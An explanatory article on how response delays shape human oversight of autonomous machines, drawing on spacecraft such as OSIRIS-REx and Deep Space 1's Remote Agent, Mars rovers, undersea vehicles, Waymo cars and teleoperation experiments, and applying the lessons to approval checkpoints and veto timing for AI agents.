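# Overseeing autonomous systems when human answers arrive minutes or hours late

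## Why a late answer changes oversight

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as supervision by at least one person, who usually has the authority to influence what the system does. The definition also fits spacecraft and undersea vehicles. The supervisor may be in the next room, on another planet or asleep, so there is a gap, called the response delay, between the machine's question or report and the arrival of a human answer. A person can correct each step if the delay is short compared with the pace of the machine's decisions. When the delay is long, the machine has to do something before the answer comes, so the person has to influence it through instructions given beforehand and review afterwards. Spacecraft engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, and it now also affects designers of AI agents, which are programs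 in which a language model carries out many-step tasks with software tools.

On 20 October 2020 the spacecraft OSIRIS-REx descended to the asteroid Bennu to collect a sample from a clearing 16 metres wide, surrounded by boulders the size of buildings. Bennu was about 334 million kilometres away, and NASA put a signal's travel time at about 18.5 minutes, so even an instant reply from Earth would have reached the craft 37 minutes after it sent a question. OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020) gives the planned timeline. Nine minutes before contact, the onboard navigation software would predict where the craft would touch the surface. About one minute before contact, at a height of five metres, it would compare that point with a map of hazards and either continue or back away. The answer to a question sent at the nine-minute mark would have arrived 28 minutes after contact. The University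 of Arizona's *OSIRIS-REx Successfully Touches Asteroid Bennu in Sample Grab* (2020) reported that day that the craft carried out the whole sequence by itself and that telemetry showed it went as expected.

People had still made most of the decisions. They chose the site, supplied the hazard map, set the limits outside which the craft would abort, loaded the commands and sent the final "GO". They had also made sure that a craft that backed away could try again later. The descent lasted more than four hours, long enough for about seven exchanges with Earth, but the one prediction that mattered came only nine minutes before contact, too late for people to judge it.

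### The oversight loop

Oversight is a loop of five steps: the machine observes something, it reports, a person judges, the reply travels back, and the machine carries it out. The response delay covers the middle three. Time lost in the first and last steps also matters, because the situation keeps changing during them.

Observation comes first because a person can judge only what the machine detects. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024) describes an undersea vehicle that inspects pipelines with a camera, a laser and an echosounder. It picks out possible cracks and sends those scans to an operator, who may ask for a closer look. If the software misses a crack, the operator never receives the scan, so even a fast and skilful operator can't catch the mistake.

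Reporting takes longer when the link has a low data rate. OSIRIS-REx could send only limited telemetry during its descent to Bennu. It couldn't send images until it had backed away and could point its larger antenna at Earth.

Judging is often the slowest step. Planning a day for Perseverance, the NASA rover on Mars since 2021, takes about six hours from the first meeting to the finished plan, according to Lydia Kivrak, a student collaborator on the mission. A signal's round trip to Mars takes at most about 45 minutes. Although the six hours cover a whole day's plan rather than one answer, a link with no delay would still remove only a small part of the rover's wait.

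The finished plan then has to wait for a scheduled time to be sent, even if it is ready early. Pegah Pashai, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explains in NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* that engineers can send commands only during reserved time on one of the Deep Space Network's large antennas. The commands must also arrive just when the rover has woken up and turned its own antenna towards Earth.

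A command may not take effect as soon as it arrives. On the day of Perseverance's longest drive, in June 2025, the rover could not set off until its motors were warm enough (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Roving on the Edge*). Operators plan a route, send it and see only afterwards how the drive went (Anthropic, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*).

### Three causes of delay

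**Signal travel time** depends on distance and the speed of light. NASA's *Space Communications* gives about 4 minutes one way when Mars is closest to Earth and about 24 minutes when it is farthest. The same page lists distances of 35 million and 250 million miles, which work out to 3.1 and 22.4 minutes and agree with Pashai's range of 3 to 22. The discrepancy makes little practical difference. Across both sets of figures, a question and its answer need 6 to 48 minutes of travel time, and adding staff on Earth cannot shorten that.

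**Missing contact windows** are periods when no messages can get through. About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and solar interference garbles radio signals. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated how long these periods would last if contact failed whenever Mars was within two degrees of the Sun in the sky. For the passages between 2034 and 2049, the result was 9 to 16 days. Some crews returning to Earth would lose contact for about three weeks.

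Equipment can shorten this kind of wait. A relay spacecraft far ahead of Earth or behind it on the same orbit could pass messages around the Sun. This would add about five minutes of travel each way, which is worthwhile to avoid two weeks of silence. Near Earth, NASA's relay satellites let craft in low orbit send data around the clock instead of waiting to pass over a ground station. Undersea gliders, small vehicles that move by sinking and rising, are also out of contact for long periods. Teledyne Marine's Redwing glider surfaces every 8 to 12 hours to reach its pilot by satellite.

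**People who are away or overloaded** cause the third kind of delay, which can occur even when the communication link works perfectly. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask Waymo's staff for confirmation. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and late replies added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the size of the backlog is unknown.

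Suppose ten people can each answer one question a minute, and twelve questions arrive every minute. After an hour, 120 questions are waiting, and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach a person. Two more people would have prevented the backlog. Adding staff therefore helps, but there must be enough people for the busiest hour, not just the average one, because a single event such as a power failure prompts many machines to send questions at once. Telling the same ten people to work faster is a poor substitute. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review can fall when approval requests become too frequent or leave too little time.

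Waymo announced a different remedy, which was to have its cars send fewer requests to humans. It began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This shortens the queue by leaving more decisions to the cars, and whether it is an improvement depends on how well they decide.

### Actions per reply

Minutes alone are a poor measure of how much control a delay takes away. Ten minutes matter little to a machine that acts once an hour and a great deal to one that acts every second. A better measure is actions per reply, the number of actions a machine could take during one response delay:

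actions per reply = response delay ÷ time per action

This comparison covers four systems: a lunar rover, a Mars rover, a glider and a software agent. According to NASA, drivers on Earth are to steer the lunar rover, VIPER, between stopping points about 4.5 metres apart, and will see the result of each command 6 to 10 seconds after sending it. VIPER's planned speed is 10 to 20 centimetres a second (NASA, 2022). On Mars, Perseverance averages 92.67 metres an hour when it steers itself, according to Maimone and colleagues. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes how the rover's software picks a path, drives about the first metre, takes new images and picks again, so one metre counts here as one action. The glider's rate of one course correction a minute is an assumption for this example. The software agent is hypothetical and acts every five seconds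 while its user is away for eight hours.

| Machine | Time per action | Response delay | Actions per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar rover (VIPER, planned) | 4.5 m at 0.1–0.2 m/s = 22.5–45 s | 6–10 s (link only) | 6 ÷ 45 = 0.13 to 10 ÷ 22.5 = 0.44 |
| Mars rover (Perseverance) | 3,600 s ÷ 92.67 = 39 s | 44 min = 2,640 s (link only, Mars at its farthest) | 2,640 ÷ 39 = about 68 |
| Undersea glider | 60 s (assumed) | 8–12 h = 480–720 min (until it next surfaces) | 480 to 720 |
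| Software agent | 5 s (assumed) | 8 h = 28,800 s | 28,800 ÷ 5 = 5,760 |

The lunar rover stays below one, so a person can look at the result of every move before ordering the next. All the other machines could act many times before an answer came. The Mars figure is also too low for ordinary operations, because it leaves out human thinking time and the wait for an antenna. On its longest day of self-steering Perseverance drove 403 metres, or roughly 400 choices of path on a single set of instructions. (What the rover may choose and what waits for Earth is the subject of a later section.)

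The software agent has the best connection of the machines compared, but it takes the most actions before an answer arrives. A message reaches it in a fraction of a second, so nearly all of its 5,760 actions result from the user's absence and the agent's speed. The number falls to 60 if the user answers within five minutes, or if the agent takes eight minutes over each action. Operators of a Mars rover cannot answer within five minutes.

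The measure's weakness is that it counts actions without weighing them. Four hundred choices of path across open ground may matter less than one deleted database. But a high count does show that people cannot approve every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws this conclusion for AI agents with long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which designers should choose by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The drawback of such checkpoints is that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

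Few agents in commercial use in 2025 could take anything like 5,760 actions unsupervised. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and, in the same period, surveyed the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which is less than a minute of work at five seconds a step. The respondents came largely through events and the researchers' own networks, and the researchers advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

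In the same survey, developers reported how long their agents could take to respond. Of the 53 agents for which they answered, 66% could take minutes or longer, and 17% had no set limit. These figures describe how long users will wait for an agent. Pan and colleagues did not report how long agents wait for a person, which is the delay that matters here.

The finding is only indirectly relevant to oversight. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could run in the background, some of them on batches of work collected hourly or overnight. If nobody needs the results before morning, an agent has time to ask a question and wait for a slow answer. But the person who could answer has probably gone home, since jobs are run overnight because people are away.

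### Four choices

A machine that reaches a decision before its overseer can reply has four options.

An autonomous system can act on the instructions and information it already has, as OSIRIS-REx did at five metres and as the Waymo cars did at most of the dark traffic signals.

An autonomous system can **ask and wait**. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual form in software, where the agent pauses, notifies a person by email or chat, and resumes once the person approves.

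An agent can ask for permission and do other work while it waits. For example, if it needs permission to send a letter to a customer, it can prepare the next three letters. This is only possible when the other work doesn't depend on the answer, and that work is wasted if the answer shows that the whole task was a mistake.

The system can instead **move to a safe state**, which it can hold for a long time with little harm until instructions come. When Mars passes behind the Sun, rover operators stop normal activities and put the rovers into a planned safe mode. Standing still is not always safe, however, because a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for an answer gets in other people's way. During the blackout, Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, which got them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

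Common rules for AI agents settle only part of this choice. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has an agent turn to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. The rule does not include response delay, so an agent following it would ask the same question whether the answer was ten seconds or ten hours away. The agent would need another rule, which accounts for what is lost by waiting, to decide what to do in the meantime.

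## Remote control through a delay and the turn to supervision

Engineers began to measure how delay affects remote control in the early 1960s, when they hoped to use remote arms on the Moon and the sea floor. In teleoperation, a person moves a control handle, a distant machine copies the movement, and the person watches the result and corrects it. Delay makes it harder to correct accurately. Suppose an operator lowers a gripper at five centimetres a second and stops when the picture shows it level with a block. If the picture is three seconds old, the gripper is already 15 centimetres too low. The operator then raises it, still relying on an old picture, and may overshoot in the other direction.

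Much shorter delays also have an effect. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people driving a mobile robot in a test first became significantly slower and less accurate as the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) found little to gain from cutting the delay below about 100 milliseconds.

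### Move and wait

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long people took to grasp a small block with an arm that could move in two directions and close its fingers. The operators watched the arm directly, and the equipment delayed their commands by 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. To the operator, a delayed command is the same as a delayed picture, because in both cases they see the result of a hand movement only after the delay.

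The operators managed such work despite the delay, which some engineers had expected to make it impossible. They made one movement, waited until they had seen its full effect, and then made the next. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously, in both simple and complex tasks. Each movement is "open loop", meaning that the operator finishes it before seeing its effect. The strategy works because by the end of each wait the picture shows the arm's current position. It also depends on the scene staying still, as a block on a table does, because a drifting object may have moved three seconds later.

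The regularity of the strategy makes the completion time predictable. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give a formula for it, which in simpler letters is:

t(I) = r + Σ(mᵢ + wᵢ) + (r + d) × N(I) + g + d

- t(I) is the time needed to complete a task of difficulty I.
- I is the difficulty. Ferrell used the logarithm of the distance to be moved divided by the error allowed at the end, so halving the allowed error adds a fixed amount to I.
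- N(I) is the number of movements the task takes, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them.
- r is the operator's reaction time.
- mᵢ is the duration of movement number i, and wᵢ is the pause after it. The formula counts the delay separately, so wᵢ has to mean a pause that would occur even without one.
- g is the time needed to grasp the object.
- d is the delay.

The delay appears once for each movement and once more at the end. If W = N(I) + 1 is the number of waits, the formula reduces to:

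time with delay = time without delay + W × d

An engineer can therefore time a task in the laboratory with no signal delay, count the waits it would need, and predict how long it would take on the Moon. Ferrell reported that predictions from undelayed data were accurate, and that a simple statistical model correctly predicted the number of movements for positioning in one dimension.

Suppose a task includes twelve waits and takes 20 seconds without a delay. A 3-second delay adds 12 × 3 = 36 seconds, for a total of just under a minute. A 40-minute delay, which is within the range for Mars, adds 12 × 40 = 480 minutes, or 8 hours.

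The same arithmetic applies when an overseer approves every step, because the machine has to wait for each approval. At 40 minutes per approval, approving the roughly 400 path choices in Perseverance's longest day of self-steering would have taken 16,000 minutes, or about 11 days, even if people on Earth had answered instantly, day and night.

### Precise work suffers most

Ferrell's arm was very simple, so Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that had six degrees of freedom: it could move in three directions and turn about three axes. Black produced the delay with two video recorders. One recorded the camera's picture on tape, which ran 26.25 inches to the other at 7.5 inches a second, so the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed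 a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and there were 360 trials in all.

All three students moved and waited, though nobody had taught them a strategy. Their tasks took about ten times as long as without a delay. Black called the factor of ten a coincidence, since a different delay would have given a different factor, and three people are too few to measure it precisely. More generally, average completion time rose almost linearly with the number of waits, as it had with Ferrell's simpler arm. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds.

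Black also timed the parts of each task separately. With a delay, carrying an object across the table took a smaller share of the total time, and positioning it took a larger share. One big movement can carry a block most of the way, but lining it up takes many small movements with a wait after each. In the plate task, the peg was half an inch wide and the hole either 1 inch or 0.625 inches. The smaller hole made little difference to the positioning time without a delay, but it slowed the work significantly with one.

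Part of the reason is that the delay made depth harder to judge. The television picture gave a poor sense of depth, and without a delay the students made up for this by moving the object quickly back and forth until it looked right. They couldn't do that when they had to wait 3.5 seconds to see each movement. Waiting was also tiring, because they had to hold the handle still, and even breathing could shift it. Black recommended a brake that would lock the arm during each wait.

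*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014) found that people start to move and wait when the delay reaches about 1.5 to 2 seconds. Subjects guided a robot arm along a path under added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds they began to pause between movements, which took longer but kept them on the path. The researchers then set a limit of 90 seconds and gave signals to keep people moving. Accuracy got much worse beyond 1.5 seconds and some subjects did not finish, so the pauses had evidently helped them stay accurate.

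That threshold varies. In the surgical tasks of *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* (2025), many participants moved and waited at delays of only 200 and 300 milliseconds. Surgery may allow less error in each movement, which would make pausing worthwhile at shorter delays.

The kind of delay matters too. In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020) had people steer a robot arm with their own arm movements. In some trials the robot started up to 750 milliseconds late, and in others it started promptly but moved slowly enough to fall behind by a similar amount. People quickly learned to work with the slow robot, whose direction they could see straight away, but found no good way to handle the late one.

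### Delayed force feedback

Some control handles push back against the operator's hand with the force the remote arm meets. This helps when there is no delay, because the operator can feel contact with a surface, but with a delay it can make the system unstable.

Suppose the arm touches a wall. The operator feels nothing yet and keeps pushing. When the force reaches the handle, it pushes the operator's hand back, and this movement is sent as a command for the arm to retreat. The handle keeps pushing for a while because it is still reproducing the earlier contact, so the hand moves back too far. Then the handle goes slack, the hand moves forward, and the arm hits the wall again.

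Whether the swings die out depends on how strongly the handle pushes. In a simplified model, each delayed push causes a movement in the opposite direction that is k times as large as the one before. If k is 0.5, a swing of 10 millimetres is followed by swings of 5 and 2.5 millimetres. If k is 1.5, the next swings are 15 and 22.5 millimetres, and they keep growing. An operator can ignore an outdated picture until a new one arrives, but a delayed force moves the hand anyway.

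Computer networks make force feedback harder to control. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, notes that varying delays and lost data can easily destabilise it. Farajiparvar and colleagues review controllers based on passivity, which requires the system to give out no more energy than people and machines put into it. This keeps oscillations from reinforcing themselves. Black suggested the simpler remedy of showing the force on a screen, where it cannot move the operator's hand.

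Another approach is for a computer near the operator to calculate the force they feel. *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) tested this with 15 people, who each made five scans with a remote ultrasound probe. The computer kept a model of the remote scene and used it to supply a preview image and a force without waiting for the link. With the model, a delay of 500 milliseconds made no significant difference to completion time or effort. This is a good result for a half-second delay, although a test with 15 people could miss a small effect.

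### Predictor displays

Engineers had been using local models for much longer to help operators cope with delayed images. A predictor display shows the operator where the machine should be now, given the commands already sent. Verplank tested one in a simulation at the end of the 1970s (*Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*).

A submersible with no cable has to communicate by sound, which takes about a second to travel 5,000 feet through water. Verplank assumed that the acoustic channel carried 10,000 bits a second and a coarse picture needed 80,000, so a new picture could arrive only every 8 seconds. With 2 seconds for the sound's round trip and 8 for transmission, at least 10 seconds pass between a command and the first picture that could show its effect. The operator keeps looking at that picture until the next one is complete, so the display has to predict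 10 to 18 seconds ahead.

The computer predicted the vehicle's position from the joystick commands and marked it with a small square on the latest picture. The square responded to the joystick at once. The operators had to follow two straight ridges across rough ground. Without the square, they could stay on course only by going extremely slowly, and one ridge took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the square, they completed both ridges in three minutes and 23 pictures.

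Verplank then let the operators request each picture instead of sending one every 8 seconds. They took about as long as before but used a half to a third as many pictures. They drove faster between pictures and stopped for 10 seconds each time they asked for one. They had gone back to moving and waiting, but with longer moves, because the square let them go further before they needed to check.

Prediction fails when the model leaves out something that affects the vehicle. Verplank's simulated vehicle had very simple dynamics and stayed at a constant height in water without currents. In a real sea, an unmodelled current of 0.2 metres a second would carry the vehicle 2 metres from its predicted position in 10 seconds and 480 metres in 40 minutes. Verplank suggested that the computer could estimate the current from the gap between the predicted and measured positions. That would help with a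 steady current, but not with a net or a boulder that no sensor had yet detected.

Even when delays are short, prediction often recovers only part of the lost time. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* (2026) tested a predictive model with people moving pegs by remote control. At a delay of 900 milliseconds, the model cut completion time by 13.6%. But people using it at that delay were still 19.7% slower than people working without it at 600 milliseconds.

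### Supervisory control

A predictor makes each wait less disruptive, but a person still steers every movement. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in 1967 that the machine should make the small corrections itself. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits and checks results. A computer beside the machine senses, compares and corrects from moment to moment, so fast corrections don't have to cross the slow link.

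A program written for a remote arm at MIT in the late 1970s took a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If it met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, turned back and repeated the cycle. Otherwise, the nut was free. If the nut takes ten half-turns, an operator who had to judge each pull across a 40-minute delay would wait a total of 6 hours and 40 minutes. With the program, the operator sends one command and gets one report, so the delay adds only 40 minutes.

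McCandlish (1967) ran one of the first tests of supervisory control in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. Operators moved a pair of fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could do this by hand or use three automatic routines, one to grasp and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower and release the block. The routines had some advantages when the task was hard to do by hand. They reduced the strain of watching more than they reduced the completion time, and they took more training to use. Operators tended to want a picture while a routine was running, just to reassure themselves that it was doing what they intended.

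A recent experiment found a much larger time saving. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) compared a joystick with supervisory control assisted by eye tracking for grasping and placing rocks. The average time per rock was 47.65 seconds with the joystick and 18.43 seconds with supervisory control. Nearly three quarters of the saving came during the grasp, where the joystick required many fine corrections. The experiment didn't compare different delays, so it doesn't show how the saving would change on a slower link. Black's results suggest that it would grow, because delay slows fine positioning most.

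People can tolerate longer delays when each command covers more. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (2023) reports interviews with people who work with remote machines. Those who steered directly accepted delays of up to 2 seconds. One participant from ocean science and engineering considered 7 to 15 seconds tolerable for low-level commands and 24 hours for high-level objectives. Spacecraft engineers have delegated the most, sending goals and leaving the craft to work out the commands.

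### Ten levels and the timed veto

Supervision can leave a person with a great deal of control or almost none. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | The whole decision |
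| 2 | Works out the options | The choice |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | The choice, with freedom to ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it and carries it out unless the person stops it in time | A veto |
| 7 | Acts and always reports afterwards | Review afterwards |
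| 8 | Acts and reports only if asked | Review on request |
| 9 | Acts and reports if it judges that the person should know | Review, if the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to act and whether to report | Nothing in that decision |

The levels apply to individual decisions, so one machine can operate at several of them. OSIRIS-REx left the choice of site to people but made its last hazard check at level 7. A Waymo car that asks staff to confirm its reading of a dark traffic light is operating at level 5 for that decision.

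Level 6 saves a busy overseer from replying unless something is wrong, but it works only if the veto period is longer than the response delay. If a machine on Mars announces an action at noon and allows ten minutes for a veto, and a signal takes 20 minutes each way, the announcement reaches Earth ten minutes after the machine has acted. Even an immediate veto reaches Mars at 12:40, half an hour too late. The designers may have intended level 6, but people on Earth have no more control than at level 7. The same thing happens without any signal delay if the machine announces an action at midnight and its overseer wakes at seven.

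A longer veto period restores control but slows the machine down. With 60 minutes, people on Earth would have 20 minutes to decide, but the machine would wait a full hour before every action that nobody opposed. Twelve actions in a row would take 12 hours of waiting, compared with 8 hours at level 5 if people approved each one immediately. If the machine announced all twelve at once, one hour of waiting would be enough, but people would have to judge the last steps before they knew how the first had gone.

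Levels 5 and 6 differ most when no reply comes. At level 5 the machine waits, and at level 6 it goes ahead. The machine cannot tell whether the overseer agrees, is asleep or never received the message. Software agents with timeouts have the same problem. Level 5 is safer if a wrong action would do more harm than a long wait, and level 6 is safer if waiting is dangerous.

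## Giving a spacecraft goals instead of commands

Operators have traditionally controlled distant spacecraft with timed command sequences, which are lists of instructions with set start times. A sequence might make a craft start turning towards an asteroid at 14:00 and take a picture at 14:30. If the turn takes 40 minutes, the craft still takes the picture at 14:30, with its camera pointing at the wrong patch of sky. The operators find out too late to correct it, so they have to schedule the picture to allow for the slowest likely turn, which leaves the craft idle whenever it turns faster.

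Operators can instead send goals and let software on the spacecraft choose the commands and their timing. NASA tried this in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, which it had launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. Two NASA centres, Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), developed the software, called Remote Agent. According to JPL, the craft was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth when the trial began, so a question and its answer took about 13 minutes to travel there and back.

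*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the trial's two goals: spend an hour every day working out the craft's position, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Within the software, a goal could also be a state to maintain for a set time, such as keeping a device on from noon until three. If the device switched off at one, the software would turn it on again, whereas a timed sequence would do nothing after sending its command at noon.

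### The four parts of Remote Agent

The mission manager stored goals covering a long stretch of the mission. For each planning period, usually several days, it selected the goals that applied and passed them to the planner with a forecast of the craft's condition. Operators could change the goals by sending edits.

The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. It began with an incomplete plan and added whatever its model of the craft required. For example, the craft needed pictures of certain asteroids to find its position, so the planner got a list of suitable ones from the navigation software and scheduled time for the camera. It then added turns to point the camera at each asteroid. Plans also had to follow rules, such as taking no pictures while the engine was running. When a choice led to a dead end, the planner went back and tried another. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

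The executive broke each task into individual commands, sent them to the craft's ordinary flight software and checked that they had worked. Plans could give a range of times for a task, so a slow turn could delay a picture without spoiling it.

The fourth part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It received a copy of every command and used a model of the hardware to predict what the sensors should show. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of faults that would explain them. For example, if the switch sensor reads "off" after a command to turn the camera on, but current is flowing, the sensor is more likely to be faulty than the switch.

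### When an activity fails

Bernard and colleagues describe what happens if the executive tries to turn on the camera and the expected readings don't appear:

1. Livingstone works out the likeliest fault and reports it to the executive.
2. The executive requests a repair. Livingstone returns the cheapest one its model can find, such as repeating the command, resetting a device or switching to a backup. If the repair works and the task has enough spare time, the plan continues unchanged.
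3. If every repair fails, the executive stops the task and discards the rest of the plan, because later tasks may depend on the camera. It puts the craft into a standby mode, which serves as a safe state.
4. The executive tells the planner what condition the craft is in and requests a new plan. The planner meets the goals as well as it can without a camera.
5. The executive takes the craft out of standby and starts the new plan.

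If the problem was too serious for this, the software would give up and wait for help from Earth.

Making a new plan took several times longer than a signal's round trip, so Remote Agent saved time mainly by leaving people out of the replanning. Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of Remote Agent's development, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that people on the ground would have needed days to produce a new plan. Leaving them out also meant that nobody checked the plan before it started. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, this is level 7, where the person can only review what the computer has done.

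### The first trial

The team had planned to build up to full autonomy, first with a 12-hour trial using a plan written on the ground, then with a six-day trial of the planner. In March 1999 the mission's managers ruled out switching the camera off, because they feared thermal effects, and limited the engine to 12 hours of running. The team replaced the six-day trial with a two-day one. Then the mission lost a week to an unrelated fault on 6 May, and the managers agreed to skip the 12-hour trial.

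On Monday 17 May, at 11:04 a.m. in California, telemetry confirmed that the trial had started. The planner was soon backtracking much more often than it had in a ground test the day before, although the team believed that conditions were practically identical. The team later found that the craft's file of asteroid targets differed from the copy on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. It handled the difference well and produced a correct plan, but the ground test had not shown how it would behave in flight.

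Engineers then simulated a failure by supplying false readings that made the camera's power switch appear stuck in the "on" position. When repairs failed, Remote Agent replaced its plan with one that left the camera on. The simulation also met the managers' requirement that the software not switch the camera off. The craft then turned towards its asteroids, took pictures while out of contact with Earth, and started its engine.

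At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team realised that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down on time. The plan had stopped advancing, but telemetry showed that the software was still running, so checking only whether it was running would have missed the fault. The controllers could detect it because they had a schedule of the software's planned actions.

The spacecraft was in no danger. The engineers sent the executive individual commands to gather more information, then ended the trial. They estimated that Remote Agent had met 70% of its test objectives.

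### Two threads waiting for each other

By late that afternoon the team had found the cause. The executive ran several threads, which are sets of instructions that take turns on one processor. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how two of them became stuck:

1. The first thread checked whether a new signal had arrived from the second. None had, so its next step was to go to sleep until one did.
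2. Before it could do so, the processor switched to the second thread, which sent the signal and then waited for one in return.
3. The first thread resumed and went to sleep, having missed the signal.

Each thread was now waiting for the other, so neither could continue. Programmers prevent this with a "critical section", a stretch of code that the processor has to finish before it switches threads. The check and the sleep should have been together in a critical section.

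The fault appeared only if the processor switched threads in the brief gap between those two steps. Testers did not control when it switched, and the timing depended on everything else that was running. JPL reported about 3,000 runs on Earth without the fault. That is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure was below about one in 1,000 per run under the same conditions. Conditions on the spacecraft, including the timing, were different, so the figure did not apply to the flight.

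Another method, model checking, could have found the fault. A model checker goes through every order in which the threads of a simplified program could run. In 1997, before the faulty code existed, Havelund and colleagues used one on another part of the executive and found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the later fault. After the flight, the group tried to find the fault without being told where it was. They started on Friday afternoon and had found it by Sunday morning.

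However, the method was labor-intensive. Building the model in 1997 took about 12 person-weeks, and the group's job was to evaluate the method, not to check all of Remote Agent.

### A new scenario but no patch

The team wrote a patch to correct the code and designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. It tested both overnight, in about ten hours. On Wednesday the managers accepted the scenario but rejected the patch.

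The scenario and the patch had each been tested for only one night, but the patch was riskier because it changed the code itself. The scenario only gave new goals and simulated faults to code that the team had tested for months. A mistake in the patch could have caused new problems, and one night was too short to rule that out. The managers also thought the old fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had a procedure ready in case it did.

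Their estimate of that risk was the weakest part of the argument, because it relied on the ground runs, which had just failed to predict the fault. In flight, Remote Agent had got stuck once in about 20 hours. If that rate were constant, the chance of another occurrence in six hours would be 1 − e^(−6/20), or about 26%. One event is a poor basis for a rate, but it gives no reason to call the risk very low. A better reason for refusing the patch was that the known fault had done no harm and the team knew how to respond to it, whereas the patch might introduce a harmful fault that they didn't know how to handle.

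The second trial took place on Friday 21 May. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, recognised a faulty sensor, and switched to other thrusters when one seemed to be stuck. The fault of 18 May did not return, but when the engine was due to start, a message about its state failed to reach Remote Agent, which therefore stopped sending start-up commands. Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was now wrong, though this turned out to be harmless.

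JPL accurately announced that the software had met 100% of its objectives. The objectives were to show that each function worked, such as making a new plan after a failure, and didn't require a run without errors. Remote Agent failed to stop the engine in the first trial and broke off its start-up in the second.

### How people kept control

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that a single command could disable Remote Agent. Either the ground or the craft's own fault protection, the software that responds to dangerous conditions, could send it. A command from Earth took nearly seven minutes to arrive, so only fault protection could send it in time to deal with an urgent problem.

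A separate manager program in the ordinary flight software carried every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. To end a trial, the manager cut off those messages and then stopped Remote Agent, so the shutdown didn't depend on Remote Agent working properly. Nayak and colleagues consider this tight control important in convincing the mission's managers that people could easily take the spacecraft back.

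Remote Agent and the spacecraft's fault protection could both have responded to the same fault, so the engineers set Remote Agent to react slightly earlier. If it failed to solve the problem quickly enough, the fault protection would shut it down and take over.

The Remote Agent team watched the trials around the clock. The software sent an average of only ten bits a second, but this was enough to report when each activity started or finished, the current diagnosis of each device and the planner's progress. The team also ran a copy of the planner on the ground to predict what the one in space would do.

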